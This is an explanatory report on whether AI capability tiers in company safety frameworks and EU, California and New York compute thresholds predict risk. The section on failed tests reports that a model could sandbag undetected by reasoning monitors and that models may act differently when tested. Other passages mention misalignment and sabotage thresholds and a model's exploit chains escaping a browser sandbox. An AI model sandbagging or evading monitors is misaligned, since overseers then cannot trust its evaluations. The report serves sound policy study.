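# Do discrete capability tiers predict AI risk or mislead regulators?

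## What is a capability tier, and what would it have to predict?

A capability tier is one of a small number of ordered bands into which a company or a regulator sorts artificial intelligence (AI) models by what they can do. The boundary between two tiers is a threshold. When a model crosses one, its developer takes on new duties, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers. Leading AI companies set out their thresholds, and the protective measures each one triggers, in published policies called safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

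The European Union also uses capability tiers. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. They must use tiers for four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

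Capability means what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone asks it to, such as finding a flaw in software or explaining how to make a toxin. Tiers based on capability attract regulators because they are simple and, in principle, checkable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, points out that testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the harm it will cause. Regulators and companies can also set the tiers before anyone has a finished product and a reason to argue that its dangers are tolerable.

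The AI Act also classifies AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter, however capable the underlying model is. One model can therefore belong to a single capability tier but many use classes. The term "risk tier" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for bands of expected harm, but the EU code uses "systemic risk tiers" for bands that developers may define by capability alone. Whether that name is accurate depends on how closely capability tracks risk.

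### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm is in the actual circumstances. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* gives the example of water spilled on the floor of a room, where people walking through may slip. If someone puts a barrier across the door, the hazard remains but the risk becomes very small. The barrier is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance of harm. It works by reducing exposure, which is how many people meet the hazard, how often and under what conditions.

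A dangerous capability resembles the slipperiness of the water. Take a model that can help people break into company networks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from such a model by dividing it into pathways (distinct kinds of attack) and multiplying three numbers for each:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

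They then subtract the harm that attackers would cause without AI and add up the differences. The total is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing tools already make possible. Uplift is a narrower term for how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the model is released, to account for who can access it. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and below 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, which let anyone download the model's numerical parameters, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. If, to use invented figures, vetting lowered the factor to 0.2 and open weights raised it to 3, the openly released model would cause fifteen times the AI-enabled harm of the same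 model behind vetting, even though both versions would have the same capability and therefore the same tier. The real ratio is currently unknown. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative and say that their evidence is weakest on this point.

Models also differ in propensity, which is how readily they do the harmful things they are able to do. Two models may be equally good at writing malicious code, but one nearly always refuses to write it while the other nearly always complies. Risk also depends on the people around the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. In the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), governments listed propensities, safeguards, foreseeable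 uses, deployment contexts and reach alongside capabilities as possible criteria for assessing risk.

Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a proxy for capability and so an even poorer proxy for risk. Risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed mostly to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and not how likely that was.

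### Four tests of a tier scheme

An imperfect proxy may still be a good one, and cancer staging offers a precedent for testing this. Doctors sort patients into a few ordered stages, and researchers can then compare the stages with how long the patients lived. *Prognosis of patients with hepatocellular carcinoma treated with sorafenib* compares five staging systems for liver cancer and gives three common criteria: patients in the same stage should have similar survival, patients in different stages should differ more, and those in earlier stages should always do better than those in later ones. *Prognostic evaluation of HCC patients undergoing surgical resection* applied the same criteria to eight systems. For AI, these criteria become tests of ordering and separation. AI tiers need two more tests, because placing a model is less settled than staging a tumour and because a tier scheme covers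 only some models and some kinds of harm.

A scheme is reliable if a repeated assessment puts the same model in the same tier. This is hard to achieve because a model's capabilities depend partly on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Caputo and colleagues add that a capability test yields only a lower bound, since a more skilful tester might get more out of the model. Their remedy, which the EU code shares, is a safety margin, so that measurement error does not put a model that scores just below a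 threshold in the lower tier. Outsiders often cannot repeat an assessment because, according to Anterola and colleagues, companies frequently rely on internal tests that third parties cannot verify. Even perfect agreement between assessors would show only that they measure the same thing, which might have little to do with harm.

Ordering holds if higher tiers bring more harm, but measuring harm per model or per use can give opposite results. A mediocre model with a hundred million users may well do more damage in total than an excellent one with a thousand vetted customers, even though each use of the excellent one is more dangerous. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors probably cares about the total, while harm per use is more relevant to a company deciding whether to widen access to a model.

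Separation is a stricter requirement. It holds if systems in the same tier are more similar in the harm they cause than systems in different tiers. Imagine four models with expected harms of 1, 9, 11 and 100 units and a threshold at 10. The tiers order the models correctly, but the models at 9 and 11 have different duties despite their similar expected harm, while the models at 11 and 100 have the same duties. Where harm rises smoothly with capability, any threshold will separate some models that are almost equally harmful, so what matters is how many it separates.

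Coverage is the share of observed harm that involves the systems and kinds of harm a scheme singles out. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point that many people at small risk may produce more cases of disease than a few people at high risk. If 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of falling ill and 99,000 have a 1% chance, the high-risk group will have about 200 cases and everyone else about 990. A programme aimed at the high-risk group therefore covers only 17% of cases, even though it has identified that group correctly. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found this pattern in dementia. Using a population sample with 29 years of follow-up, *How many future dementia cases would be missed* concluded that most future cases will arise among people at normal risk.

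Low coverage can be acceptable. A scheme designed around weapons of mass destruction will miss most fraud, and its designers may be content with that, as long as nobody takes a lower tier to mean that a model is safe. High coverage alone isn't worth much, because a regulator could reach 100% by putting every model in the top tier and counting every kind of harm, but the tiers would then no longer distinguish between models.

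### Predictors and triggers

A tier can do badly on these tests and still be a sound reason to take precautions. Smoke alarms are a similar case. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* cites a 2010 poll in which 73% of the people whose alarm had gone off blamed cooking. A sounding alarm is therefore a poor predictor of a dangerous fire. But according to Vision 20/20's *The Smoke Alarm Problem* (2019), the death rate per 100 fires has been twice as high in homes without alarms as in homes with them. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of household that installs an alarm, but few people would conclude that they should remove their alarms because cooking sets them off.

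The reasoning behind this compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed danger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses it to explain why the body so often produces pain, fever or anxiety when there is no real danger: the signs are uncertain, and responding does little harm, while failing to respond can be fatal. If a response costs C and would avert a loss L, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/L. A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is therefore worth having at any probability above one in a thousand, so a threshold that triggered it could be well placed even if it were wrong 99 times in 100.

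This argument justifies a precaution, but a threshold is useful only if models above it are more likely to cause a catastrophe than models below it. Otherwise, the same calculation would justify the safeguard for all of them or for none, and the tier would contribute nothing. So a trigger needs some predictive power, though far less than a good predictor has. The response must also impose little burden, and people must keep responding. UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* reports that when smoke alarms fail to operate in fatal home fires, the most common reason is that someone disconnected them, often to silence nuisance alarms.

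Company definitions tend to combine a prediction about risk with a decision about how to respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from an earlier framework by the AI company Anthropic, under which reaching a capability threshold signals both a meaningful increase in risk if safeguards stay the same and a need to upgrade them. Evidence could refute the predicted increase in risk, but the decision to upgrade depends on costs and on how much risk people will accept, as well as on the facts.

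### Testing against rare events

Records of everyday harms such as fraud exist, though they are patchy. It is much harder to check whether capability tiers predict the catastrophes for which companies and regulators chiefly designed them. If each model in an upper tier had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and each model in a lower tier had a 0.1% chance, that tenfold difference would make the tiers very good predictors. But if we observed twenty models in each tier for a year, and their risks were independent, there would be about an 80% chance (0.99²⁰ × 0.999²⁰) of seeing no catastrophe in either tier. That chance would be the same if the lower tier were actually the more dangerous one, so a year without a catastrophe couldn't show which tier was riskier. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk per model in one tier is below 1% would take about 300 model-years without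 a catastrophe, during which the models, their users and society's defences would all have changed.

Other industries successfully use limits on very rare events. According to Koessler and colleagues, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion flight-hours. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen.

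Precautions also make the prediction harder to test. Anthropic's prediction concerned a model under its existing safeguards, but the company changes those safeguards when a model crosses the threshold. The later record therefore shows only the risk that remained after the upgrade. If models in the top tier cause little harm, the threshold may have marked a real danger that the safeguards contained, or there may never have been much danger.

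Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for catastrophe. They compare how people perform a task with and without a model (uplift studies), set AI agents to attack simulated networks, and collect reports of incidents and near misses. Each substitute requires an assumption about how the small or artificial harm relates to the large one. Caputo and colleagues are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity, because they expect AI to exploit weak systems before it can break hardened ones, so that minor harms appear before major ones, and because channels for reporting attacks already exist. But when Anterola and colleagues applied their expected-harm method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

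## How do AI companies sort models into tiers?

The best-known safety frameworks come from Anthropic (first published in September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (May 2024). They differ in how many levels they have, what they compare a model with and what the company must do when a model crosses a threshold. All three companies have since revised their thresholds.

### Anthropic's safety levels

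Anthropic originally sorted models into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level covered both a class of models and the safeguards those models needed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

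Anthropic then moved away from a single scale of levels in stages, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it stopped using ASLs as labels for models and kept them as names for sets of safeguards, so that it could match protection to a specific capability. It also no longer required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running, because it had come to believe that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not warrant them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to a biology threshold and far from one for automating research, in which case no single level describes it.

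Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, completed the move away from a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), replacing it with a table of thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now uses ASLs only as names for safeguards already in use. For future models, it considers lists of controls "overly rigid" and would rather have developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe enough.

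Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers the automation of research and development. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. The misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be above it inside an AI company and below it at a bookshop's help desk.

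Some of these boundaries moved within a few months. In the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. Because the new version requires more capability but less severe harm, the same model could cross the threshold under one version and not the other.

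The research threshold moved further. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under the July text of the Anthropic policy, models cross it if they can replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic adds that it would not count a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Under the second condition, the same model could therefore cross the threshold in normal circumstances but not during a chip shortage that cancelled out the speed-up. Anthropic says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

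### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI removed the earlier Low and Medium levels because they played no practical part in its work. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release them.

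In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI then requires security controls around the model, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them (zero-day exploits) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

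This framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" it to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The company had realised that training and testing a powerful model could be dangerous before any customer used it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage from research to release, but no rewritten framework seems to have appeared by early December.

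### Which harms the criteria leave out

OpenAI gives unusually explicit reasons for tracking some capabilities and not others. A capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
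4. Net new: the outcome was not achievable at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The severity criterion alone excludes most of what people complain about in AI. If a model helped swindlers take $500 each from ten million people, the $5 billion loss would be a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI requires. Harassment, biased decisions and bad medical advice would usually fall short too, unless the harm from one event or pathway added up to a disaster. The fifth criterion tends to exclude slow harms that people can still correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in what they read online. The net-new criterion excludes crimes that were already as easy and cheap before modern AI, though they could qualify if their cost fell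 far enough.

Other harms lack tiers because they are hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to a secondary list because much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It put a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown on the same list because its account of how the harm would occur was not yet mature. These omissions reflect gaps in knowledge, so outsiders can't infer from a missing tier how dangerous models are in those areas.

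OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without specifying which one they failed, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It handles political manipulation through usage rules and investigations instead. Google kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and the EU code requires one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, does have headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so documents from the same company can differ in which harms they cover.

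OpenAI designed its tiers to cover few kinds of harm, which doesn't mean that it ignores the rest. It never claimed that models rated High would draw more complaints about fraud or bad advice, so counting those complaints would not test its tiers.

### Google's Critical and Tracked levels

Google calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google defines a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then looking for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to harm in one of these ways. Google has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for the acceleration or automation of AI research.

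In April 2026 Google added a lower tier with lighter procedures, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark the point where a model might cause "significant but not severe" harm. One TCL covers weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out how people are using it and to get around basic oversight. No TCL covers cyberattacks or manipulation, so Google has one boundary in cybersecurity, while OpenAI has two and Anthropic has none.

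Google's cyber level applies to a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Such a model needs protection against theft at Google's security level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google must also review the model before outside release. The review includes a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google decided against recommending stronger security because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and because tighter controls would slow innovation. Its choice of safeguard therefore depends on society's resilience and the effect on innovation as well as on the model.

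The phrase "expected harm" makes this more than a capability threshold. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage each successful attack does, as Anterola and colleagues' formula showed. Two assessors could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached Google's level, because one expects more attackers.

Google deems a model that reaches no CCL or TCL to pose an acceptable level of risk, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The reliability of that inference depends on how complete the list of harms is and how accurate the tests are. The inference is weaker for cyberattacks and manipulation, which have no TCL to identify a model that could do significant but not severe damage.

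### Three versions of one biology threshold

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people of limited skill or means make weapons of mass destruction, but they word it differently, and the wording affects which models cross it.

| | Anthropic: known weapons | OpenAI: High | Google: uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with basic relevant technical training | Actors with low to medium resources |
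| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Which weapons | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known chemical or biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| What a crossing triggers | ASL-3 protections, including filters, vetted access and security controls | Security controls during development, and misuse safeguards before outside release | Security level 2+, misuse safeguards and a safety case before outside release |

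"Significant" and "meaningful" have no numerical definition. If a model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 2% to 4%, one reader could call that a doubling and another an increase of two percentage points.

A model's tier also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach High even if a dozen rivals already offer the same help. Releasing it today might add almost no risk. The companies account for this when they choose safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI announces it. Google considers what other public models can do, how widely it will release its own model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. Assigning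 a tier is the start of a risk assessment, and the companies consider much of the information about exposure only afterwards.

### From threat model to tier

To place a model in a tier, a company first needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and where an AI model could help. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests whether a model can supply critical information at those stages, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and whether it can operate tools that would help, for instance by ordering ingredients online. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models.

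Next, OpenAI runs automated benchmarks. It sets a score for each one in advance and treats a result above it as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. To try to match a determined attacker, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. They run it at its strongest settings with the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. This deliberately leaves propensity and safeguards out of the measurement, so the tier describes the hazard and is a poor guide to how the product will behave with ordinary users.

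Experts then examine some models more closely. They may try to draw out dangerous behaviour, run laboratory studies with human participants or bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI uses these studies partly to check whether its benchmarks measure the right thing. But if a model scores below the benchmark cutoffs, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and end the assessment. This saves a lot of work on weak models, though a benchmark that misses a dangerous skill can also prevent the study that would have found it.

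The last step is judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that someone must investigate further. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations. In October 2024, Anthropic abandoned tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A tier therefore reflects a company's judgement of a body of evidence, which is harder for an outsider to reproduce than a test score.

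### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

When a model breaks into a well-defended computer under controlled conditions, the test proves that it can break into at least that computer. But a model that fails the test may still be capable of it, because the tester may have used poor prompts or tools, or stopped too soon.

The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model solves a difficult step in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will see a failure 95% of the time. An attacker who lets the same model try fifty times, and can tell a right answer from a wrong one, has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

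This has happened, at least mildly. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models. Better techniques can also appear after release, so a model that failed a test in March even with the best techniques available may pass it by September. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

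A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to underperform strategically in adversarial tests, it could do so without detection by the monitors that read its reasoning. This does not show that Astra hid anything during its ordinary evaluations, but it weakens the case for clearing a similar model because of poor scores. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a way around sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

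A passing score is also limited evidence, because the test may measure a narrower skill than the one the threshold describes. Many biology benchmarks measure knowledge, but a person who knows how to carry out a procedure may still fail in the laboratory. A model may also have seen the answers during training, in which case a good score reflects memory and the company has to build a new test. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure only when the test closely resembles the dangerous task.

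### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that a model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

Nine months later, Anthropic conceded that its preset levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of its quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

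The quick tests worked while models failed them, because a model that lacked textbook knowledge was unlikely to be much help to a novice. Once models passed, the tests could no longer show whether a model would make little difference to a would-be attacker or a large one. That is a problem for reliability, the first of the four tests in the previous section, because two competent assessors could put the same model in different tiers from the same scores without either making an obvious mistake.

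### Automated research and a moving line

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the full automation of entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work required above the threshold, even though the model was formally classified as below it.

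Version 3.0 of the policy appeared two weeks later without a threshold for entry-level research. Its research threshold starts when AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams. Concern about sabotage moved to a separate threshold based on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. The change is reasonable because a model's opportunities for sabotage depend more on its access than on whether it could do a junior researcher's job. But it also means that nobody will find out whether later models would have crossed the old threshold, and any historical comparison of Anthropic's tiers has to account for the change in definitions.

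### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High for cybersecurity, a level OpenAI had first assigned to a model in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical capability. Without waiting for a firm verdict, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored all agentic use of it for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard.

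On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so in any of OpenAI's categories. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than Sol and wrote much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised from a published list.

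Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it linked several flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where a browser runs untrusted code. Opening a file was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence, because the tests closely resemble the dangerous task and Astra passed them. But the wording of the threshold still left OpenAI to judge whether the results met it. The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert-led examples in the announcement involve one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", which OpenAI interpreted in September as working without a person guiding each step. A stricter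 committee might have asked for more systems, or for proof that Astra could choose and attack a target without anyone setting up the exercise. OpenAI's reading seems reasonable, and few people would want to wait for Astra to break more systems.

The two announcements came 25 days apart and were consistent, which counts in favour of the process. But a strict test of reliability would require a second team working independently, without knowing the first result. Here, the same company made both assessments, and the later one built on the earlier. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

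The results are also for the version of Astra available to vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The default version for ordinary customers has tighter limits. Both versions carry the Critical label, even though only a small group of vetted users can reach the dangerous capability.

### Treating doubt as a crossing

When companies cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they treat it as though it has. Anthropic says it did this in every such case. OpenAI applied its first Critical-level controls to Astra while it was still unclear whether the model had reached that level. Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below each CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between assessments. By the smoke-alarm reasoning, a company that takes these precautions does not need to know exactly where the threshold is.

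The cases above give this reply some support, since the rule has so far worked tolerably well as a way of triggering precautions. Astra would have been in the right tier for safeguards from 7 August even if the proof had taken until late December. Anthropic found that it could meet the ASL-3 standard without undue disruption to its operations, and the requirement pushed it to build better filters.

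The precautionary rule places a model in the upper tier when assessors can't rule out the capability, which makes the tier less useful as a predictor because placement depends on the quality of their tests. Two laboratories could have equally capable models, but only one might have a test sensitive enough to show that its model falls short of the threshold. If the other has only quizzes that every modern model passes, it must treat its model as having crossed the threshold. The models would then be in different tiers although they are equally dangerous. If tests keep saturating, most new models will land in the upper tier by default, and the label will be of little use in deciding which of them deserves more attention.

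Anthropic found another drawback when it tried to persuade others to act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to present to governments and rival companies, but its own doubts made for "a weak external case". A company can impose precautions on itself because it is unsure, but it will struggle to convince a competitor to take on the same burden for that reason.

The rule also becomes harder to follow as safeguards become more expensive. The same doubt may justify a cheap filter but not halting a company's main project. OpenAI's policy was to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic warned that the protections it had envisaged for its higher levels might be impossible without collective action. For example, it cited RAND's judgement that it is "currently not possible" to meet the strongest security standard for a model's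 weights, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

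## Do legal compute thresholds pick out dangerous models?

Company tiers depend on capability tests, which can take months and still leave experts unsure. Laws in the European Union, California and New York start from training compute, which is easier to measure. They attach duties to general-purpose models trained with more than a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs.

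### The European Union's line at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text current to 27 July 2026). The explanatory note on the Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption therefore uses training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

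Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. Open-source models are normally exempt from these two documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

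A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission finds the argument too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

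The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not done so by late July. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

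### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. The law's text, as copied in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

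The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's for severe harm.

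Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the amended version closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The original applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version uses California's definition instead (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amendment also switched the test for a "large" developer from compute to revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, these developers must publish safety frameworks, and a new office in the state's Department of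 Financial Services will administer the law.

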